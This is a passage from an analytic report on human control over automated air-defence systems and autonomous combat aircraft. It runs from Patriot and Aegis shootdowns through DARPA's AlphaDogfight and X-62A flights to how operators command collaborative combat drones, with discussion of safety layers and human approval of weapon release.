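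Ding is more doubtful that better operators would have helped. In his view, the contractors and the Army settled Patriot's design before its future operators could try it properly, then left crews to cope with its faults. Hawley criticises the same development process but gives training more weight. The southern battery's decision to hold fire is some evidence for Hawley's view, because its officers used the same system and caught the error. But they also had more time than White's battery, so their skill may not have made the difference.

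The authorities also disagreed about individual blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. Central Command, which ran the war, told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

In an earlier disaster, people decided to fire with correct data available. The cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first Aegis ships, was in the Strait of Hormuz investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised an attack. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

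The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The Navy and Congress attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people expecting an attack overlook evidence that does not fit.

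Ding gives more weight to the design of the displays. They showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for adding a rate-of-change display.

The computer may also have confused the crew more directly. According to one reconstruction that Ding discusses, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Another explanation is that the crew misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as decreasing altitude.

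The crew did not simply accept what Aegis showed, so automation bias does not explain this case well. The case does show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person has a false picture of the target, even with four times as long to decide as the Tornado's attackers had. An automatic mode might not have spared the airliner either. A climb does not establish that an aircraft is civilian, and the result would have depended on the rules the same crew had given the computer.

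### The X-45A trials, 2002 to 2005

While Patriot crews struggled to supervise a system that could fire by itself, engineers in California were testing unmanned jets that left the decision to attack to a person. Boeing had built two of these jets, called X-45As, for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first flew in May 2002. In 2003 the Pentagon combined the project with a similar Navy project, which used Northrop Grumman's X-47A, to form the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS).

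The X-45A was meant to attack ground radars and anti-aircraft missile sites. In April 2004 one of the two aircraft dropped an unarmed guided bomb on a test range, and in August a single operator controlled both in flight.

During a demonstration flight in February 2005, the two X-45As were patrolling when they received an alert about a simulated anti-aircraft site. Their software compared their positions, fuel and notional weapons to choose which should attack. That aircraft changed course, and the operator on the ground authorised the simulated strike. A second, hidden site then became active, and the other X-45A attacked it.

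The operator was in the loop for weapon release, and on the loop for manoeuvre and for the choice of which aircraft would attack. The operator could therefore direct two jets without flying either, but could still refuse a strike. A Reaper crew controls only one aircraft, so it has no such choice to supervise.

The trials provided much less evidence of how well an operator could judge a target. The sites were simulated and stood on a test range, so a false alarm could not kill anyone. The X-45A also did not have to find and identify other aircraft in the air. Like the CCA missile shot of July 2026, the trials showed that the aircraft could wait for approval, but not that the approval would be sound in a real battle.

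The X-45As made their last flights in August 2005, and the Pentagon ended J-UCAS in a defence review published in early 2006. The two services in the programme wanted different aircraft. The Air Force put strike missions first and turned to a new long-range bomber, while the Navy was more interested in reconnaissance and jamming and needed a jet that could operate from carriers. The Navy continued with its own programme, whose X-47B landed on a carrier in 2013. J-UCAS did not end because of how the X-45A divided control between software and operator. Planners had considered having the weapons officer in the back seat of an F-15E direct several unmanned jets by data link. The Air Force tested a similar idea from an F-22 twenty years later.

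### How far air defences resemble combat drones

In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) apply the lessons of Patriot to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). They argue that operators need to understand how the targeting system works, know enough about the situation, and be able to examine the system's targeting decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. They had learned to trust the software, were cut off from the wider air picture, and had about a minute to question what they saw.

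But a battery or a ship defends a place, while a combat drone goes looking for aircraft. Phalanx relies on an object's fast, direct flight towards the ship as some evidence of its purpose. An aircraft approaching a drone on patrol could be an enemy, a friendly fighter on its way home or an airliner, and the two may be converging because of the drone's own movement. Identification is therefore likely to be harder for the drone, which weakens the case for letting it fire unless a human vetoes the shot.

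Waiting is also more dangerous for a ship than for a drone, because the ship's crew may die if they hold fire too long. A drone has nobody on board and can often turn away, so a commander can accept the risk of losing it while a person checks the target. This argument is weaker when the drone is protecting a crewed fighter from an attack that is already under way. American policy since 2012 has reflected the difference by making an exception for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

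Friendly pilots can also plan around a battery more easily than around a drone, if they know where the battery is. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors depend on this, and the British inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered the Patriot positions. A drone moves, so fixed corridors protect other aircraft from it only if its software keeps it from firing into the corridors. Its supervisor also has to rely on a radio link, whereas a Patriot crew sits beside its launchers and can still stop a shot after losing contact with headquarters.

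Even fixed defences still make this mistake. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The announcement did not give a cause or mention automatic firing, so the incident is evidence that identification remains hard in crowded airspace, whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

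## Software that flies air combat, 2019 to 2026

Researchers have worked on automatic air combat since the 1950s, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) recount in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Many earlier programs followed written rules, such as slowing down sharply when an opponent closes in from behind so that the opponent flies past. In 2019 DARPA began testing programs that learn to fly by trial and error in simulated fights. Because nobody writes out a learned program's manoeuvres, its supervisor cannot look up what the aircraft will do next.

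### How a learned flight policy works

A flight policy is a function that turns a description of the current situation into a command for the aircraft. In a learned policy, the function is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted over many simulated fights. In flight, the policy repeats the same loop:

1. Read the aircraft's own state, such as its height, speed and angle of bank.
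2. Read the latest tracks of other aircraft, from sensors or a data link.
3. Calculate a command.
4. Pass the command to the flight controls, then start again with the new situation.

Lockheed Martin built the program that Pope and colleagues describe. Fifty times per simulated second, it read the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. It then set four controls: the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle.

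Another network chose between three styles of flying ten times a second. One tried to get behind the opponent and into a position where the opponent could not dislodge it. Another took the most damaging shots available, even if they left the aircraft open to a counter-attack. The third was more cautious, and accepted doing less damage to keep its attacking position.

In other designs, the learned policy controls the aircraft in less detail. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulator for combat beyond visual range, the policy commands a change of heading, altitude or speed every 0.4 seconds. A conventional flight controller converts each command into movements of the control surfaces, so the policy doesn't have to learn to keep the aircraft stable. CCAs similarly separate flight autonomy from mission autonomy.

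### What "hundreds of decisions" means

Descriptions of air-combat software often stress how many decisions it makes and how quickly. Aerospace America, for example, lists "split-second maneuvering decisions" among the measures of a dogfight. The numbers are large because the loop runs so often. In the longest fight that the AlphaDogfight simulator allowed, which was 300 seconds, Lockheed's program would have produced:

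- Sets of control commands = 300 seconds × 50 per second = 15,000
- Choices of flying style = 300 seconds × 10 per second = 3,000

At that rate, the program sends 500 sets of commands in ten seconds. Most are small corrections, like a driver's constant movements of the steering wheel. Even a choice of style changes nothing if it repeats the previous choice.

Decisions to fire are much rarer. In *BVR Sim*, each command includes a yes-or-no choice about whether to fire. A two-minute engagement would contain 300 such choices, but the aircraft in Sun and Tan's speed tests carried only six missiles, so at most six of the choices could launch one.

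A person approving each shot in that engagement would have only a handful of decisions to make, so the speed of the steering loop is a good reason to let software steer but doesn't justify letting it fire. The time available for each shot matters more to the decision about firing, and it can range from many seconds for a missile at long range to less than one second for a gun in a turning fight.

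Because firing is a separate output, designers can leave it out, turn it into a request on an operator's screen, or wire it to the weapon. Anduril used the request option in a demonstration for journalists, in which a drone fired at a J-35 fighter only after the operator gave permission, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions*.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

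DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which aimed to automate dogfighting and build pilots' trust in the automation. It chose eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the trials at APL, describe these opponents in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The teams fought APL's programs in late 2019 and January 2020, and fought one another for the first time in May.

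The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Heron's program was especially accurate in head-on gun attacks.

Heron's program then fought an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He flew a simulated F-16 while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The five fights began at different altitudes, with neither side at an advantage.

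The program won all five fights without being hit, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft met head-on. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost.

The program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights if each had been a toss-up. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5-0. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several conditions favoured the software.

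The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and attitude of its opponent, without any sensor error. Aviation Today (2020) points out that this never happens in real operations, and DeMay and colleagues also call it unrealistic. Perfect information was especially useful for aiming. A program did damage only when its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide. At the far end of the cone:

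- Radius = 3,000 feet × tan 1° = about 52 feet, or 16 metres

At that distance, a sideways radar error of 20 metres would have put the centre of the real aircraft outside the program's cone, even if the program had aimed perfectly at the reported position.

APL tried to give Banger the same information the software had. His headset showed the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed. But he had to read these displays while flying, whereas the simulator sent the software exact numbers 50 times a second.

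The program also did not follow rules that shape how pilots fight. In training, Air Force pilots must not pass within 500 feet of another aircraft and may practise gun attacks only from certain angles. Banger followed such rules at first, then tried to copy the program's more aggressive style. The program did stay within the F-16's physical limits, so it did not win by making turns the real aircraft could not make.

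Both sides had only guns. With missiles, the fight might have ended before the aircraft were close enough for a head-on gun attack. On the other hand, Banger did not feel the forces of hard turns, which would have tired him in a real fight.

The 5-0 result also doesn't measure how well software decides whether to fire. In the simulator, a program did damage automatically whenever its opponent was in the cone. It didn't have to pull a trigger, avoid hitting friendly aircraft or identify the enemy.

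Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE, said the win came in "this limited environment". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16. He expected an uncrewed aircraft to use it first.

### The X-62A flights

ACE put its software in a real jet in December 2022, 28 months after the final. The jet was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 converted to test different flight software. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Chris Cotting, research director at the Air Force Test Pilot School, compared it to a whole simulator laboratory "crammed" into an F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their programs and flew several times over a few days at Edwards Air Force Base.

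The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests. They often revised a program overnight and flew it the next morning.

The flights included the first dogfight between the X-62A and a crewed F-16, in September 2023. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, two pilots sat in the X-62A for safety while the software flew both attacking and defensive manoeuvres. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that figure is the speed at which they were closing:

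- Closing speed = 1,200 miles per hour = 1,760 feet per second
- Time to cover the gap = 2,000 feet ÷ 1,760 feet per second = about 1.1 seconds

Unlike Heron's program in 2020, the software in the X-62A had to follow the training rules, and *Flying* reports that it followed all of them. The 2,000-foot distance was four times the 500-foot minimum that had shaped Banger's flying habits but had not applied to Heron's program.

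DARPA and the Air Force did not say who won when they announced the dogfights in April 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software flew better than the pilot in the F-16. The flights are stronger evidence that learned software can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, at least on a test range with pilots ready to take over. Edwards Air Force Base also presented them mainly as proof of safety.

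On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A. Johns Hopkins APL had helped prepare for the flight with tests that began in April. For about an hour, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 twisted and looped for the better position, coming within 1,000 feet of each other, according to Fortune (2024).

Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the software, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. But the flight had tested manoeuvring in a simulated fight against an opponent identified in advance, so it gave him little evidence of whether the software could tell an enemy from a friend or recognise when to hold fire. Fortune also reports objections from arms control experts and humanitarian groups, who want limits on weapons that can kill without a further human decision.

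The dogfight tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. In February 2026, Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, mentioned VISTA as one of the programmes that help pilots learn to trust autonomous aircraft. He added "future maybe Venom", referring to a project to fit ordinary F-16s with autonomous flight software. His remarks are in the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript of the discussion, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026).

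Some of ACE's partner companies also work on combat drones. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Shield AI as one, and Shield AI's mission autonomy software flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A in February 2026.

### How a safety layer restrains the software

Testers can't read a neural network as they would read a list of rules, and they can try only a small share of the situations it might face. Its behaviour in a known situation can also vary with the hardware it runs on. Pope and colleagues ran the same network with the same inputs on different types of graphics processor and found that its outputs differed by around 0.000001. These differences built up over thousands of steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss.

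Engineers can reduce the danger by putting a separate program, a safety layer, between the learned policy and the flight controls. The safety layer doesn't have to be good at combat. It checks each command in a few steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The safety layer predicts where the command would take the aircraft.
3. If the aircraft would stay within its limits, the command goes through unchanged. The limits can include a minimum height, a maximum turning force, a distance from other aircraft and the edge of the test area.
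4. If it would not, the safety layer weakens the command or replaces it with a recovery manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
5. The policy regains control once the aircraft is safe, or a pilot takes over.

The prediction is necessary because an aircraft can't stop descending at once. Suppose that a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, that it needs one second to begin its recovery, and that it then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity takes up about 1 g, which leaves about 4 g to curve the flight path upwards:

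- Height lost in the first second = 200 × sin 45° = about 141 metres
- Radius of the pull-up = 200² ÷ (4 × 9.81) = about 1,019 metres
- Height lost in the pull-up = 1,019 × (1 − cos 45°) = about 299 metres
- Total = about 440 metres

AlphaDogfight set a minimum height of 1,000 feet, or about 305 metres. A safety layer with the same floor would have to step in at about 745 metres. If it waited until the aircraft reached 305 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground.

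Training in simulation can also discourage a policy from flying low, but it can't guarantee that the policy never will. The safety layer has an advantage because engineers can write down its rules and test them separately, even when they replace the learned policy every night. This is one reason for CCAs to keep safety-critical flight software separate from mission autonomy, which the Air Force wants to update often.

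However, a safety layer whose limits are too cautious interrupts manoeuvres that would have been safe, and an opponent could exploit the interruptions. The layer also can't keep a safe distance from an aircraft that its sensors haven't detected.

The same method can restrict firing. A safety layer can block a launch outside a permitted zone, or block every launch that lacks an approval signal. However, it can only check conditions that engineers can define and sensors can measure. It can check whether the aircraft is above 305 metres, but often not whether a track is an enemy bomber. A safety layer could have stopped Heron's program from passing too close to Banger, but would not have helped a Patriot crew that had the wrong symbol on its screen.

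### From dogfights to combat beyond visual range

Beyond visual range, steering is less urgent but the information is worse. Sun and Tan list some of the problems: deciding whether a radar track is good enough to act on, rationing missiles, supporting a missile after launch and evading incoming missiles. AlphaDogfight's simulation supplied the opponent's exact position, which is not available in real flight, so success there is little evidence that software can handle these tasks.

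In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that learned software for this kind of combat had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June, with a pilot in the cockpit. The software, Centaur, came from the German defence company Helsing. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

Centaur carried out the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so. The pilot was therefore on the loop for manoeuvre and in the loop for weapon release. The tests used no live missiles. They moved learned software for long-range manoeuvring from the simulator to real flight, but did not show how well its cues would work with several aircraft in the area, some of them friendly.

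DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme addresses this harder problem of groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AIR began with six contractors and entered its second phase with four. The programme is developing software that can carry out a mission across several aircraft in uncertain, changing situations. It is also developing fast computer models that account for uncertainty and improve as they receive more data.

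AIR's plan was to start in simulation, continue with a human in the control loop and finish on an uncrewed combat aircraft. The plan resembles ACE's move from the simulator to the X-62A, except that the last stage would have no safety pilot on board.

### Separating manoeuvre from the decision to fire

Researchers divide manoeuvre and firing in different ways, which affects where a person could give approval. The table compares Lockheed's program with four simulator projects from 2025 and 2026. Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) simulate an F-16 that has to ration its weapons and defences (*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*). Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) simulate gun fights between teams (*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Cilan, Demir and colleagues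 (2026) teach software to fly loops and rolls as examples for student pilots (*Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*).

| Project | Flying | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | The policy moves the flight controls | No trigger: the simulator counts damage when the opponent is in the cone |
| Sun and Tan | The policy requests a heading, height and speed | The policy gives a yes or no, and the simulator picks the target and missile |
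| Jung and colleagues | One part of the policy manoeuvres | Another part decides whether to use a weapon, before the manoeuvre |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | A "commander" policy picks attack, engage or defend, and lower policies steer | The lower policies include a shoot command |
| Cilan and colleagues | The policy moves the flight controls | None |

*BVR Sim* looks like the easiest place to add human approval, because an operator could give the yes or no to fire instead of the policy. However, the simulator picks the target only after a yes, so the operator would not know which aircraft the missile would attack. A real system would have to show the target first. The design could allow this, because Sun and Tan keep separate target and weapon commands at a lower level of the simulator.

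In Selmonaj and colleagues' team simulation, a person could take over the commander's job and choose "attack", but the lower policy would still determine when to shoot. To approve each shot, the person would also need to control the shoot command.

The work of Jung and colleagues shows why withholding the trigger can also affect how the aircraft flies. Their policy first decides whether to use a weapon, and then chooses a manoeuvre that suits the decision. Leaving out a term for the general tactic, they multiply two probabilities:

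- Probability of a combined action = probability of the weapon decision in this situation × probability of the manoeuvre, given the situation and the weapon decision

A person could make the weapon decision while the software flies the aircraft. But software trained with instant weapon decisions may fly badly while it waits for a person to decide. It might reach a good firing position, hold it for too long and become an easy target. Developers would therefore need to test the flying with realistic delays and refusals, even if the software never controls the weapons.

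These projects all remain in simulation, and their simulated weapons are often crude. In the team simulation, an aircraft in the gun's firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each 0.01-second step, so its chance of surviving three steps there is less than 1%. The zone extends to 3.5 kilometres, almost four times as far as the one in AlphaDogfight. Software trained under these rules has had little practice in judging whether a real shot would hit.

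Sun and Tan compared two ways of guiding a simulated missile, but they call the result a rough check, not a validation of a real weapon. In their flying tests, a policy trained only in a simulated F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four other types of aircraft, even after they adapted the flight controller to each type.

In a companion paper, *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), the trained programs won 80% of simulated battles against other programs, with ten aircraft on each side. The paper also describes a link to a military simulator in which people can fly with or against the software, but leaves collecting data from such fights to future work.

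The team wants AI to remain "supportive rather than autonomous" when lives are at stake. Its simulated aircraft can shoot without human approval, so the builders of a real aircraft would have to add that restraint.

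## How pilots and ground operators command combat drones, 2021 to 2026

The person in charge of a YFQ-44A leaves the steering to software. When the aircraft first flew, in October 2025, the operator pressed a button to launch it, and software flew the planned route and landed. Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, quotes an Anduril spokesperson as saying that nobody was "flying the aircraft behind the scenes with a stick and throttle". Anduril calls the operator "on the loop" and says it did not design the aircraft for remote piloting.

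### One sortie, from planning to landing

In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out tactics for CCAs, flew a YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base without engineers or test pilots at the controls. The unit's operators used a ruggedised laptop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Most of the steps below come from those flights, and the rest come from other tests.

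Before take-off, people choose the route, area and limits, and upload the plan from a laptop. The ground crew inspects the aircraft and loads its weapons, which in April were inert AIM-120 missiles. The operator then starts the taxi and take-off. Flight autonomy software steers the aircraft to the runway, sets the throttle, takes off and follows the planned route while the operator monitors it.

Operators can leave mission autonomy off until they need it. In a February 2026 test of General Atomics' YFQ-42A, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an operator turned on the mission autonomy from a ground console, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026).

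Suppose that the first tactical order is to patrol a rectangle of airspace. The operator chooses the task and marks the area. Mission autonomy decides where to fly inside it, when to turn and where to point the sensors. Even the direction of a turn matters. Take a jet flying at 200 metres per second, parallel to the left-hand boundary and 5 kilometres inside it, that reverses course with its wings banked at 45 degrees:

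- Turn radius = 200² ÷ (9.81 × tan 45°) = about 4.1 kilometres
- Sideways distance needed to reverse course = 2 × 4.1 = about 8.2 kilometres

*A Rulebook for Surprises*, a War on the Rocks article by a test pilot who has flown with the software for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), describes the software's first live flight on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay there. For example, a left turn might take the jet about 3 kilometres outside the area, while a right turn would keep it inside if the rectangle is wide enough. A human pilot would see this at a glance, but the software may not get it right. On this flight the aircraft made a bad turn, and the test pilot ordered it onto a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the danger of a collision.

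Next in the sortie, the operator changes the order. In the test pilot's example, the patrol area loses one corner, so the operator sends the new boundary and the software works out a new path. A human pilot would probably follow the new edge, but the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. The operator then has to judge whether this is a clever solution or a fault, and can send another order if it looks dangerous.

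To end the patrol, the operator recalls the aircraft. Software plans and flies the return, and the aircraft lands by itself. Afterwards, the operators use the laptop to collect the flight data and run checks.

The test pilot argues that the Air Force should teach operators to expect surprising behaviour and judge it on its merits. Pilots normally treat a surprise as a malfunction, but an operator who overrode every unexpected move would lose much of the software's potential benefit. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, but the test pilot finds no guidance on telling a good surprise from a bad one. The test pilot proposes a manual that covers all aircraft with the same software and rates each task by how hard it is for the software, because people's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to this.

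The flight with the bad turn supports this argument poorly, because the unexpected turn was an error and the right response was the traditional one, to intervene. The test pilot also had experts on call and a safe heading ready, which an operator in combat may not have. Operators also need time to judge an unexpected action, so the advice suits a slow patrol better than a manoeuvre close to friendly aircraft.

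### Flight autonomy, mission autonomy and A-GRA

Collins Aerospace supplies mission autonomy software called Sidekick for General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplies Hivemind for Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants to be able to change this software without redesigning the aircraft, so it owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), and requires the companies' software to comply with it.

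In simplified form, an order passes through the system like this:

1. A pilot or ground operator picks a task on a display, such as a patrol, and marks where it should take place.
2. A data link carries the order to the aircraft.
3. Mission autonomy works out the manoeuvres and sensor use that the task requires.
4. It exchanges data with the aircraft's own systems in the form that A-GRA lays down.
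5. Flight autonomy flies the manoeuvres and keeps the aircraft under control.
6. The aircraft reports back, and the person can change the order.

If every aircraft accepts the same kinds of message, the Air Force can replace the mission program at step 3 without changing the rest. It could then buy software from one company and aircraft from another.

The idea goes back to Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme to develop one set of autonomy software for several aircraft. The software first flew in spring 2021 on the UTAP-22, a small jet derived from a target drone, and moved to the larger MQ-20 that June. Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* includes a May 2021 photograph of an F-16 test pilot observing a UTAP-22 flying under its own computer's control.

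In 2022, Major General Scott Jobe, who was in charge of planning at Air Combat Command, rated automatic take-off, landing, routing and fuel planning as "pretty good", according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*. He said a fighter pilot could tell a drone to "fly formation off me", with the distances and other settings already fixed. Most of these tasks belong to flight autonomy, and the harder work of turning a combat order into tactics had not yet been done.

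General Atomics and Anduril began competing openly to build the aircraft in April 2024, but the Air Force kept the software competition largely secret. Officials said in July 2024 that five companies were working on mission autonomy, but withheld their names for security reasons. The Air Force confirmed on 12 February 2026 that Collins and Shield AI were working on the software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said the work with both companies proved that the Air Force was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

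February's integration put each company's software on a different aircraft, so it did not show that one aircraft could run both. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports, from Anduril's account, that a YFQ-44A flew with Hivemind, switched to Anduril's own Lattice software and then landed, all in one flight. This was a better test because it showed that one aircraft can carry two mission programs and switch between them. To show that one program can run on different aircraft, the Air Force would need to fly the same program on both CCAs.

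Hivemind has flown other aircraft, including a Navy target drone, an Airbus helicopter and the MQ-20. But even with a common standard, a program may not fly every aircraft equally well, since aircraft turn, climb and use fuel differently. A software change can also make a familiar aircraft behave in unfamiliar ways, so operators would need retraining even if their on-screen controls stayed the same.

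### Orders from the ground

General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A with the Sidekick software in February 2026. For more than four hours, a person on the ground sent what the company called "various commands", and the software carried them out "with high accuracy". Neither Air & Space Forces Magazine nor The Aviationist lists the commands or gives a figure for the accuracy. The flight shows that the software could work with the aircraft for several hours, but it is hard to tell how difficult its tasks were.

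Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A later that month. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, reports that the test included updating the mission in flight, which an operator must be able to do to change a patrol area or switch tasks. Taylor's account also comes from the software's maker.

In the April flights, the intended users operated the controls. They sent new orders during taxi and flight, and prepared the aircraft for its next flight at a simulated forward base. The main ground equipment was Menace-T, Anduril's portable command system, which includes the laptop. Anduril says "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training could support the flights.

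The exercise mostly tested whether a small team could keep the aircraft flying from a basic airfield. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the exercise was meant to refine operational and logistical procedures, but does not give the number of sorties or the orders. TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* mentions that a YFQ-42A had recently had an accident on take-off. TWZ asked the Air Force whether that aircraft had been due to take part in the exercise.

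In July the Air Force tested the idea again at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Over several days, airmen refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded inert missiles and launched the aircraft again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The drones also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios.

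The Air Force is looking for a ground system that can control production aircraft. In August 2026 it finished the first trials of a Portable Command and Control Enclave at an Air National Guard base in Ohio. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Finishes 1st Prototype Phase of CCA C2E* describes how vendors set up their equipment in rough conditions and then demonstrated its software and network connections. The Air Force plans a second phase before it chooses a supplier.

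### Orders from a fighter cockpit

A ground operator can give full attention to the drone, but a fighter pilot also has to fly, watch the radar and avoid being shot down. The first known flight in which an F-22 pilot controlled a drone took place over Nevada in October 2025. The electronics company L3Harris fitted matching radios to the F-22 and the drone, an MQ-20, and the pilot gave orders on a tablet. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that the F-22 had a computer that accepts software from other companies, so engineers could add the drone controls to its existing systems.

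Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22 and led the work, described the controls as "simple and intuitive". But a vice president at General Atomics admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026).

At Edwards in February 2026, an F-22 again directed an MQ-20. The fighter ran government autonomy software, and its pilot used Bashi, an interface from the company Autonodyne, instead of the earlier tablet setup. SlashGear considers the new interface smoother to use, but gives no measurements of how long each order took or how much the pilot had to look away from other tasks.

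FlightGlobal notes that the F-22 strictly limits its radio and radar emissions to stay hard to detect, which already makes it difficult to communicate with other crewed aircraft. Giving drones broad orders helps because a pilot who orders a patrol may need to send only a few short messages, while someone steering the drone by hand would have to transmit constantly.

In summer 2026, crewed fighters flew with both CCA types for the first time but did not control them, according to the Czech report *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* (Centrum.cz, 2026). The October flight with a YFQ-44A was the first in which an F-22 pilot controlled a real CCA. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not identify the drone's autonomy software, so the only clear advance over the February test was the aircraft.

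In December 2025, the US Navy tried a different arrangement, in which a virtual F/A-18 led two real BQM-177As, jets that normally serve as targets. The jets flew with Hivemind software over a test range in California. The F/A-18 ordered them to defend set patrol locations, and they responded according to that task when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* also reports that the drones used the Navy's version of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

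| Trial | Source of the orders | Real drones commanded | Orders made public | Simulated or inert parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Nevada | F-22 pilot with a tablet | One MQ-20 | Fly a specific mission profile | No details given |
| December 2025, US Navy | Virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177As | Defend set patrol locations | The F/A-18 and both enemies |
| February 2026, Collins software | Operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A | "Various commands" | No details given |
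| February 2026, Edwards | F-22 pilot with the Bashi interface | One MQ-20 | Change waypoints, manoeuvre, patrol, engage a threat | The engagement |
| April 2026, Edwards | Operators with a laptop | YFQ-44A; number in the air at once not given | Taxi, take off, take on new tasks in flight | The missiles |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | High-level directives only | The combat tasks |

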